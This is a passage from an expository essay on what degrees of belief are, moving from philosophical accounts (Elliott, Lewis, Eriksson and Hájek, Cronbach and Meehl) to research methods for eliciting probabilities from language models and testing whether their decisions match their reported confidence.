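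Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and small apples, he takes the small one. No fixed ranking of apples explains both choices. He may follow a rule of never taking the biggest apple, or he may believe that his host wants it. Both explanations imply these choices, but we can tell them apart by asking him, or by letting him find out that the host dislikes apples.

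Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the second test, since it produces another choice, but they would have to ignore what the guest says, even if he is honest. That restriction seems odd if the goal is to predict what he will do at the next dinner.

### A monk with no preferences

Dietrich and List rely on at least a mild form of functionalism. They hold that playing the role of a belief is a sign of being one, even if being a belief involves more than that. But if the role is to guide choices, it is not obvious what to say about the beliefs of someone with no reason to choose anything.

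Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest stands across the valley from him and that K2 does not. But "he is indifferent among all things", so no bet will reveal his beliefs. They conclude that if such a monk is even conceivable, any account that defines degrees of belief in terms of preferences is wrong.

Elliott thinks the monk is conceivable. He advises against objecting that even a monk would prefer not to be kicked in the shins, and so nobody could be like this. In any case, the problem doesn't depend on the monk. As we saw with Savage's axioms, a person with ordinary preferences may have too few of them to determine a single probability.

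Elliott's own reply starts with two monks, Zee and Zed. Suppose that Zee believes to degree 0.9 that the mountain is Everest, and Zed believes it to degree 0.6. For someone with degree of belief p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is Everest has the expected utility

p × u(£1) + (1 − p) × u(£0)

Neither monk cares about money, so u(£1) and u(£0) are equal, and the ticket has the same value whatever p is. Even if new information made both monks certain that the mountain is K2, they would still be indifferent.

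But we can ask what they would prefer if they kept their beliefs and began to want money. If every pound were worth the same to them, Zee would pay up to 90p for the ticket and Zed up to 60p. Their beliefs therefore have different powers, even though neither monk uses those powers, much as salt is soluble even when it is kept dry. Elliott thinks Ramsey meant this when he called the degree of a belief a causal property of it. On this view, a monk without preferences is not a counterexample to the theory, because the theory itself implies that such a monk could exist.

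Elliott develops the idea with an imaginary robot called Robo. Its head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", each with many possible states. The state of one compartment alone never determines what Robo does, and different pairs of states sometimes produce the same behaviour. Investigators keep "bel" in one state, put "des" through all its states, and record the preferences that result. They repeat this for every other state of "bel". Elliott argues that if Robo's design follows something like expected utility theory, two different sets of beliefs will never produce the same full collection of preferences. The investigators can therefore work out what each state of "bel" represents, even if Robo currently wants nothing.

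This works if every prize is worth the same to Robo in all circumstances. If not, a milder form of the problem with Ana and Clara returns. Suppose the investigators could give Ana Clara's desires. Ana's price for the £1 ticket on rain would fall from 67p to 50p, while Clara's would stay at 67p, so Clara must be more confident of rain. But the prices would be the same if Clara's desires made a pound worth twice as much on dry days, and Ana's and Clara's degrees of belief in rain were 2/3 and 4/5 instead of 1/2 and 2/3. Swapping desires therefore shows who is more confident, but not how confident each woman is. To find that out, the investigators would need something else, such as the state that "bel" goes into when Robo learns that the chance of rain is exactly one half.

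### What is inside

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a different objection, aimed at Dietrich and List. It argues that functionalist claims about the mind reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If that is right, a functionalist who says that Ana has a belief is saying no more than an economist who says that she behaves as if she had it.

Another robot might always do what Robo would do, but by looking up each situation in an enormous table. No part of it stays the same while its desires change, so the investigators would find nothing to label "bel". If having a belief only requires behaving as though something inside played the right role, both robots have beliefs, and the objection succeeds. But Elliott requires a state that investigators could identify and hold fixed, and only Robo has one. This makes his functionalism a claim about how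 people are built, and nobody has found a separate "bel" component in the human brain. Elliott accepts that human brains are messier than Robo and requires only states that fit the role closely enough.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a simpler example to show that something can fit a description without being what it describes. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank clerk who never gets tired, but that doesn't make it one. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires, because it derives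 them only from his preferences.

Elliott can make sense of this story because he identifies a belief by what a state does in a typical person whose mind is working properly. If the state in Holmes's head would lead most people to act like Moriarty, Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs, and the injury has cut them off from his preferences. This answer is better than saying, as a functionalist might, that the story makes no sense because nothing in Holmes now acts like Moriarty's beliefs.

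Beliefs also have many effects besides guiding choices. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out that someone who is confident of being liked may do well socially, and that an athlete who expects to fail may perform badly. Neither effect requires the person to weigh up options. Christensen thought it suspicious to define belief by only one of these effects.

Elliott agrees that the other roles matter, but gives the connection with preferences more weight. He illustrates this with a points system in which three roles are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and a state needs at least 4 points to count as the belief in question. The 3-point role is necessary, because the other two add up to only 3, but it isn't enough by itself. Elliott thinks guiding preferences is like the 3-point role, and that a state without that connection "just ain't partial belief".

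His main reason is that this connection explains the numbers. Ana's degree of belief in rain is 0.7 because the value she places on a ticket that wins a prize if it rains is 70 per cent of the way from the value of nothing to the value of the prize. An athlete may perform worse as he loses confidence, but that wouldn't explain why one belief should be 0.6 and another 0.3. This is a good reason to use preferences when we choose a scale, but less clearly a reason to think preferences are essential to belief. We can measure temperature by the height of a column of mercury, but things would still be hot or cold if there were no mercury.

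### When interpreters disagree

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached the question as an outsider trying to understand someone would. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of people unless we assume they are mostly consistent and mostly right.

In Lewis's version, as Elliott explains it, a good interpretation makes a person's behaviour look reasonable given her beliefs and desires. It should also fit how she would behave if she learned new things. If several interpretations do this equally well, we prefer the one on which her beliefs and desires make sense for someone who has lived her life and seen her evidence. Lewis called this requirement charity.

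From Ana's bets alone, we can't tell whether her belief in rain is 1/2 or 2/3, but the principle of charity can help us choose. If we know that she has just heard a forecast of 50 per cent and that she takes taxis in the rain, 1/2 is the better interpretation.

Interpreters can still disagree. Elliott describes a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet, but acts in a way best explained by a strong belief that there is one. He thinks we would say that the child believes in the werewolf. Meacham and Weisberg describe people who know that cockroaches are harmless, but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Here we are supposed to say that an emotion has interfered with the belief's effect. But someone could just as well say that the child knows the closet is empty and is frightened anyway. Both interpretations make sense of the child's behaviour,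 and the rules don't specify how to weigh behaviour against evidence.

One way to deal with such a disagreement is to say that if the best interpretations differ, there is no fact about what the child believes. Davidson thought that some differences between interpretations were no more troubling than the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That is reasonable when we can convert one interpretation into the other, but here we can't, because one interpreter would try to comfort the child and the other would try to show that the closet was empty.

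Alternatively, we could say that one interpretation is right and the other interpreter has missed something. But then what he missed, rather than the interpretation, seems to make it true that the child believes in the werewolf. Lewis moved some way in this direction in his later work, where he no longer interpreted people one at a time. He looked for the interpretation of a type of inner state that works best across typical members of a species, and applied it to everyone in that state, including a "madman" whose behaviour it doesn't fit. This is very close to Elliott's functionalism.

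Zee and Zed are a harder case for an interpreter. Elliott supposes that the two monks have had essentially the same experiences and evidence, so the principle of charity gives an interpreter no reason to assign them different beliefs. Neither monk has any preferences to explain. If their beliefs still differ, the difference must lie in something an interpreter would never find by studying their lives and choices.

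### Leaving belief undefined

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should stop trying to define degrees of belief in other terms and treat them as a primitive notion. Mathematicians don't define what a set is, but they can say a great deal about how sets behave. Similarly, we can describe how degrees of belief should respond to evidence and combine with desires without defining them as bets, preferences or anything else.

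This proposal can account for the loyal owner, the puritan and the monk, since each can have beliefs that don't show up in bets. It is also the least surprising view for most people, who have never thought of their opinions as betting prices.

One problem with treating degree of belief as a primitive notion is that it doesn't explain what makes a belief of 0.8 twice as strong as one of 0.4. We might try to get the numbers from comparisons between beliefs, without using preferences. For example, the monk could be more confident that he is looking at Everest than that a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses (probability 7/8), but less confident than that it will land heads at least once in four (15/16). His degree of belief would then be between 0.875 and 0.9375, even though he wants nothing. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott calls this kind of method epistemic.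 He prefers to use decisions, because standard theories of rational belief make assumptions about what the numbers mean that are hard to justify from comparisons alone.

The proposal also weakens some familiar arguments. Ben was willing to pay 1.20 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1. If his degrees of belief are by definition the prices he would pay, then they break the rules of probability. If belief is primitive, that conclusion needs a further premise connecting his prices with his beliefs, and anyone who uses the argument has to defend that premise. Eriksson and Hájek would not mind this, since they think the definition was wrong.

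For an investigator, the most serious problem with treating belief as primitive is that it doesn't help when measurements disagree. In an earlier example, Ana believed to degree 0.7 that it would rain, but £100 was worth more to her on a dry day, so her choices between rain and the roulette wheel gave 0.625. If she also says "70 per cent" when the neighbour asks her, he has two numbers, and being told that belief is primitive doesn't help him decide which one to write down.

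Meacham and Weisberg favour what they call a modest response to the question of what degrees of belief are. They treat degrees of belief as theoretical notions that grew out of everyday talk about confidence. Psychologists would have to do serious empirical work before anyone could say exactly what these notions are, or even be sure they are useful. This response also leaves belief without a definition, but investigators can work towards one.

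### A network of measurements

Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed how to validate a test of something that no single procedure defines. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things we can observe. A test of anxiety is valid to the extent that its scores behave as these laws predict anxiety will. For example, scores should rise before an examination and agree reasonably well with other tests of anxiety.

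Temperature shows how a network can correct one of its own parts. People first judged temperature by touch and would never have trusted a thermometer whose readings contradicted touch about ice and boiling water. But a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, while a thermometer there reads nearly the same in both seasons. Because different thermometers gave consistent readings that fit what people knew about melting and boiling, people came to think that touch was wrong about the cellar. They did not have to define temperature as the reading on a thermometer to think this.

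The neighbour can treat Ana's two numbers in the same way. He suspects that the prize is causing the discrepancy. From what £100 is worth to her in each kind of weather, he works out that a belief of 0.7 should produce an answer of 0.625, which is what he found. He then repeats the comparison with a prize she can use equally well in any weather, such as a book token, and gets 0.70. He now has good reason to reject 0.625, because his explanation predicted both the size of the error and that it would disappear with a different prize. Agreement between the other two numbers would not be enough on its own, since they could share a fault.

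The idea of a single belief behind all three answers is useful here because the neighbour used it to decide what to try next. An operationalist could describe the same results as three different beliefs, one for each procedure, but would then have no reason to expect the book token to bring the answer back to 0.70.

The reasoning depends on other parts of the network, any of which could be mistaken. For example, Ana may prefer to read on wet days, which would make the book token worth more to her then. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possibilities when a prediction fails: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the theory poorly. When Danz and colleagues found that students misreported a chance they had just read on the screen, it was fairly easy to blame the way the students were asked, because hardly anything else could have gone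 wrong. It is much harder to tell which part has failed when people report opinions about the weather or their own ability.

Construct validity doesn't settle whether beliefs are real. An economist could use the whole network and still regard the belief at its centre as a convenient summary. But he would be summarising what people say and how they respond to evidence as well as what they choose, so he would have given up Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction to choices.

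The measurements might also reflect more than one construct. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players often chose actions that made little sense given the beliefs they had just reported. Suppose further studies found that people's reports agreed closely across methods of asking, and that their actions also agreed with one another, but that reports and actions kept yielding different numbers. We could then reasonably say that people have one state that governs what they say and another that governs what they do. Bridgman would have given the two measurements different names from the start. Cronbach and Meehl's method would distinguish two states only if the evidence required it, and each state could still differ from the number any one procedure produced.

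## How are probabilities elicited from a language model?

Researchers can compare what a language model says with how it bets, as Ana's neighbour could with Ana. Unlike him, they can also read probabilities directly, because the model computes one for every word it might write next.

Given a text, called the prompt, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a setting called temperature is 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and when it is 0, the program always takes the most probable token. Developers first train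 the model to predict existing text, and then to give answers that people rate highly.

### Four ways to ask about rain

Suppose a researcher gives a model Monday's weather report for Ana's town and wants the model's probability of rain on Tuesday. The simplest prompt is "How likely is it to rain here tomorrow? Answer with a number from 0 to 1." If the model writes 0.7, that is its verbalised probability. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that one group of testers noticed that such numbers cluster on round values, as people's do.

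The researcher can also ask "Will it rain here tomorrow? Answer Yes or No" and look at the token probabilities before the program draws one. Suppose "Yes" has 0.63, "No" has 0.27, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The usual step is to ignore the other tokens and rescale:

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70

If the model answers in a sentence, the researcher must find the token that settles the answer. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call it the pivot token. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between Pampers and Huggies diapers. Some replies began "I would choose" and others "Based on the information provided", so the pivot token's position varied. The method is harder to use with models that reason at length before answering, and impossible if the company releases only the final text.

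A researcher can estimate the probability that a model answers "Yes" by asking it the same yes-or-no question 100 times at temperature 1 and counting the "Yes" answers. Seventy of them give an estimate of 0.70, but this estimate is noisy. If the model's long-run share of "Yes" answers is 0.70, the share in a sample of 100 will typically differ from it by about 5 percentage points.

The remaining method is to find the point at which the model changes its decision. The prompt might be "You can hold tomorrow's picnic or cancel it. If you hold it and it rains, you lose 7 points. If you cancel and it stays dry, you lose 3 points. Which do you choose?" If p is the probability of rain, cancelling has the lower expected loss when 7p is greater than 3(1 − p), which is when p is above 0.3. The researcher can move this threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing the two losses while keeping their sum at 10.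 If the model cancels at every threshold up to 0.6 and holds the picnic from 0.7 upwards, its choices fit a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. By Schervish's result, a series of decisions like this is a coarse version of a scored report.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presents the same decision in three forms. The first is a bet that gains 2 points if an event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't, which is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The second is a choice about whether to act when missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same threshold. The third is an instruction to act if the probability is above 33.3 per cent.

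### A probability of writing "Yes"

The 0.70 from the tokens is the probability that the model will write "Yes" rather than "No", and it may not be a probability of rain. If Ana believed in rain to degree 0.7 and someone asked her the same yes-or-no question 100 times, she would probably say yes every time. A model that gives the more likely answer would do the same, so the token and counting methods would both return a number close to 1.

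Training gives some reason to expect a closer match. When a model learns to predict text, its developers in effect score it with the logarithmic rule. Suppose a diary entry begins "On Tuesday it". The model scores best by giving "rained" a probability equal to the share of such entries in which that word comes next. But people may be more likely to mention the weather when it is bad, so even a model that predicted diaries perfectly could overstate the chance of rain.

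*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that we could read a next-token probability as a credence. It also reports that models can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using the same information in their next-token probabilities. Lovering et al. (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, found that models' probabilities were biased even when the text implied the chances, as with dice. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options regardless of how likely each was, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

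Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which they could calculate every probability exactly. They read the probabilities of answer tokens from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, asking about an event in one prompt and its opposite in another. The two probabilities should add up to 1. In the version of the model trained further after text prediction, they added up to about 1.8 on average, because the model leaned towards the same answer both times. When Chen and Li swapped the order of the options and their labels, the excess over 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.44. They could not establish the cause, but probabilities that depend so much on the layout can't mainly reflect the event.

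A token probability can therefore stand for a probability about the world only if each answer corresponds to one outcome and the prompt leads the model to produce outcomes as often as they would occur, instead of picking the best answer. The researcher can check this by asking about coin flips and dice rolls, and by changing the order and labels of the answers. This check is unnecessary if the researcher wants to predict the model's own output, as in the diaper study. Sun and Zhang use "model belief" there as a label for the token probabilities and take no position on whether models have beliefs.

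### No money and no memory

Methods for eliciting beliefs from people usually rely on money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a researcher can offer a model a bet, or promise to pay it by the quadratic rule, but the model can't receive the payment and might not care about money even if it could. It has no utility for money that we could correct for, as we could with Ana's square root, and we have no reason to think the rule gives it an incentive to be honest.

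Some researchers state a scoring rule in the prompt even though the model receives no payment, so the rule can only work as an instruction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the quadratic formula and added that an honest report has the highest expected score. They also trained a model with a quadratic reward for accurate probabilities. Such training changes how the model will answer in future, but it doesn't give the model a motive when someone asks for a probability.

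The costs in the picnic question are also only numbers in a prompt. Ana's neighbour had to find out what £100 was worth to her, whereas a researcher has to find out whether the model applies the stated costs. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the cheaper action. It chose reliably with reasoning switched on, and chose the right action 87 to 90 per cent of the time with reasoning off. Some of its switch points without reasoning may therefore be wrong because it failed to work out which action was cheaper.

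Keeping one answer from influencing another is easier with a model than with a person. Asking Ana for her opinion may change what she does next, and she may adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. A model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of previous prompts, so the researcher can prevent both effects by asking for the probability and each decision in separate conversations.

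Separate conversations with a model may not measure the same opinion. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages. If a reported probability and a decision from separate conversations disagree, the elicitation methods may be the cause, or the model may have reasoned its way to a different view. Asking everything in one conversation avoids that problem, but then the model can make its later answers fit the earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence within one conversation as a weaker test than coherence across several.

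### Do the procedures agree?

Sun and Zhang prove that token probabilities and counts agree on average at temperature 1, though not in general at other settings. Once the model has written the words before the pivot token, the chance that it picks Pampers is the rescaled token probability. Averaging this probability over all the ways the reply might begin gives the share of replies that pick Pampers. The two methods gave almost identical curves for GPT-4o, with 1,000 runs at each of 16 prices. Token probabilities require far fewer runs, because each run supplies a probability instead of a single choice. To estimate the effect of price to within 10 per cent, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with counts.

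Both numbers describe the same output, so their agreement doesn't show that either is a good measure of belief. The output also depends on the answer format. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, GPT-4o's choices changed more sharply with price.

Verbalised probabilities gave a very different result in the same study. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and chose them about half the time at 34 cents. When Sun and Zhang asked how likely it was to buy each brand, GPT-4o gave Pampers a probability between 42 and 49 per cent at every price.

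This was plainly wrong as a forecast of GPT-4o's own choices. The model may have been describing shoppers in general, or it may have had no access to its own tendencies. Sun and Zhang leave the reason open and compare the error to people's difficulty in saying exactly how strong their preferences are. A model that can't predict its own shopping may still give sensible probabilities for rain, so the result is weak evidence against verbalised probabilities about the world.

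Sun and colleagues compared reports with switch points on questions that had a correct answer. Each prompt contained a table of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. The researchers elicited a probability under the quadratic rule and, separately, decisions at nine thresholds. They could infer a probability from the decisions only if the model switched no more than once, in the right direction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did:

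| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3 | 82.0 | 90.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4 | 58.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

Coin-toss decisions would pass about 2 per cent of the time, since only 10 of the 512 possible patterns qualify. But a model that ignored the costs and always gave the same answer would pass every time, so the reports are needed as a second check. The reports matched the switch points fairly closely for the three models at the top of the table, and less well for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. GPT-5.5 did worse with its reasoning off. The comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out every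 case without a clean switch. For Qwen 3.6, this excluded more than half of the cases with five features.

Smolin and Wilder found a similar difference between strong and weak models. They asked about kidney disease in real patients, hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the form of the question. They often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet, which in a person would look like caution with money. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, showed hardly any difference between forms of the question.

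In the best models, a single verbalised probability also predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers combined did. This is good evidence that the number contains most of the relevant information. However, the analysis fits a separate threshold to each decision, so a model whose reports were consistently too high could do just as well. The result therefore isn't evidence that the number is on the right scale.

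### Do the numbers obey the laws of probability?

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models with probabilistic identities. These are sums that must come to zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as

P(rain) + P(wind) − P(rain and wind) − P(rain or wind) = 0

The models' judgments were often incoherent, and they departed from the rules in systematic ways that resembled people's errors.

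More recent models do better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. For example, if a weather front has a 0.5 chance of arriving, and rain has a probability of 0.9 with the front and 0.5 without it, the overall probability of rain must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near one half. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

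Other tests measure how a model changes its probabilities when it gets new evidence. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, and gives black clouds a probability of 0.8 before a wet day and 0.2 before a dry one. By Bayes' theorem, it should raise its probability of rain to 0.8 when told there are black clouds. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to this standard. They tested models trained only to predict text, and measured the probabilities before and after the evidence using token probabilities from separate conversations.

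Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often did better on tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. In the example, black clouds might in fact appear before 40 per cent of dry days. The correct answer would then be 0.67, and a model that guessed 0.7 without using its own figures would be closer than one that calculated 0.8 from them.

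An incoherent report can still be faithful. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Chen and Li describe a commercial decision model called Jev that gave an event a probability of 0.84 through one interface and 0.97 through another, when the correct value was 0.694. Averaging them or choosing one would not have helped much.

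### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein thought researchers should look for beliefs inside the model, for two reasons. The first was that the models of 2024 did no long-term planning and could act only by producing text. This reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents. The second reason, that researchers can read and alter every number in the network, still holds. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for such a state, which can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

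The first standard is accuracy. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. For degrees of belief, this means a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule. But researchers can only test this on settled facts, where true statements also tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a small program, called a probe, that reads a model's internal activity and had seemed to detect what the model believed. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not".

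Coherence requires the state to roughly obey the laws of logic and probability. It should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two probabilities should add up to about 1. However, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also be coherent.

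Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because it is useful. If a method works on facts we can check, uniformity gives us a reason to trust it on questions we can't. They mention weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A model without uniformity might still keep track of the truth, but in different ways for different subjects.

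The last standard is that the model must use the state to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the state. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. The researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

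This is easy to interpret because we know what a helpful answer would be. In general, true beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform or to deceive, but what it writes depends on its aim. Researchers who alter a state must therefore know what the model is trying to do before they can predict how its answer should change, much as the neighbour had to know how Ana felt about getting wet.

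## Do language models act as if they held the beliefs they report?

Outsiders rarely have the access needed to alter states inside the strongest models, but anyone can compare a model's reports with its choices, as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker did with people. If a model reports a 70 per cent chance of rain and then plans the day as though rain were very unlikely, its report is a poor guide to what it will do.

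### Bets on the wrong side

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions all opened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised an answer. They took each model's probability in two ways, from the number it stated and from its token probabilities for "T" and "F". Then they gave the model an imaginary sum of money and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

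Suppose a model reports 0.6 for an event and the market puts it at 0.4. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents and is worth 60 by the model's own figures, so the model should bet on the event. If the market is at 0.8, the ticket costs 80 cents and the model should bet against the event, even though it rates the event more likely than not. Each of the seven models picked the side its reports favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and strong models such as GPT-4o often picked the wrong side more than half the time. Their bets were still fairly consistent, and mostly stayed on the same sides when the researchers changed the goal from the highest average winnings to a more cautious one.

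The researchers had first checked that the models could do the arithmetic, using a fair coin and a market that put heads at 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, but Gemma 2 9B sometimes didn't. A fair coin is easier than a real question because neither side is likelier, so the model only has to find the cheaper ticket. With a real question, it may bet on the outcome it thinks likely even when that ticket is overpriced, and so choose the wrong side without having changed its opinion. The market's probability is also evidence, so seeing it may change the model's opinion, and a model that fully adopted the market's probability would see no advantage in either side.

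The same study included two other tests that didn't involve odds. In one, the models answered trivia questions, and in a separate conversation they could call a search tool that always gave the right answer but were told to use it only if unsure. In the other, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it backed down. The models generally searched more and backed down more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was weak, and in the search test it was absent for some models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had bet badly, acted most consistently with their confidence when challenged. A model that seems to ignore its confidence in one task may therefore use it in another.

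Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch and suspect that both are partly true. Their methods may have missed the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no settled confidence at all.

Models may also answer out of habit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when the penalties were high and lost heavily, although a rule based on their own stated confidence would have done much better. A student who never leaves an exam question blank makes the same mistake, but she can still have an opinion about which of her answers are right.

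### An agent that is only nearly rational

To tell whether a model lacks a belief it reports or just acts on it clumsily, researchers need a standard that allows for habits, noise and unusual preferences. Yamin and colleagues propose one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Because a model's preferences are hard to determine, they assume nothing about its utilities. They test whether a roughly sensible agent, with any preferences, could believe the reported probability and still choose as the model did.

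Their agent doesn't always take the best action. It gives each action a a probability q(a), chosen to make

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

as large as possible. EU(a) is the action's expected utility according to the agent's belief, and C is a cost that depends on how the agent spreads its choices. Without the cost, the agent would always take the best action. One common choice of cost makes it take the better action more often the bigger the advantage. In the picnic example, holding the picnic on a wet day loses 7 points and cancelling it on a dry day loses 3, and such an agent would cancel with probability

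1 / (1 + e^(EU(hold) − EU(cancel)))

If its degree of belief in rain is 0.5, cancelling has an expected utility of −1.5 and holding −3.5, so it cancels 88 per cent of the time. At 0.3 the expected utilities are equal and it cancels half the time. At 0.2 it cancels 27 per cent of the time.

Another cost describes an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default, which might fit a model that answers by default. Others describe agents with preferences that an observer can't see. The agent can have any utilities that depend only on the action and the outcome. If they could also depend on the particular case, we could explain any decision without referring to the agent's beliefs, for example by supposing that it likes diagnosing this patient.

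### Does the report leave anything out?

Whatever such an agent wants, an honest report of its belief must pass two tests. The sufficiency test requires that, given the reported probability, the action carries no further information about the outcome. If a is the action, p the report and θ the outcome, then

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease. In a separate conversation about each patient, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The reported probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But half of the patients the model diagnosed are ill and only a sixth of the others are, even though it reported the same probability for both groups. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say", since its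 decisions drew on information that its reports left out.

If half of each group had been ill, 0.3 would have been a bad forecast, but the model would still have passed. The test only measures whether the model's report matches the belief it acts on.

A near-rational agent passes the test because the details of a case affect its choice only through its belief. If it has the same belief about two patients but treats them differently, the difference is noise unrelated to which of them is ill. An agent that turns probabilities into decision weights, as in prospect theory, passes for the same reason, so such weighting can't explain a failure.

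### Do choices follow the report?

The monotonicity test requires that, as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices move towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. With two actions, this means diagnosing the illness at least as often at 0.6 as at 0.4. If the model can also decline to decide, we can place that option between the other two by letting d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if she is healthy. Let D(q) be the average of d over the model's choices when it reports probability q. D(q) must never fall as q rises.

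The proof takes only a few lines. Let q be the agent's choice probabilities at a belief p, and q′ its choice probabilities at a higher belief p′. Write V(q, p) for the expected utility of choosing according to q when the belief is p. Since q is best at p, and q′ is best at p′,

V(q, p) − C(q) ≥ V(q′, p) − C(q′)

V(q′, p′) − C(q′) ≥ V(q, p′) − C(q)

When we add these together, the costs cancel, and what remains simplifies to

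(p′ − p) × (D(q′) − D(q)) ≥ 0

Since p′ is larger than p, D(q′) can't be smaller than D(q).

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If D never falls, we can construct a cost C that makes the observed choices the best ones, much as any slope that never decreases is the slope of some convex curve. If the report is also sufficient, an agent with that cost would produce the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes as the model. The investigator doesn't have to know the utilities in advance and only needs to find one set of values for d that keeps the choices in order.

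A model that picked its numbers and actions at random would pass the sufficiency test and the weak form of the monotonicity test, since its choices would stay level rather than move in the wrong direction. The researchers therefore also looked for strict order, in which any change in the choices is in the right direction.

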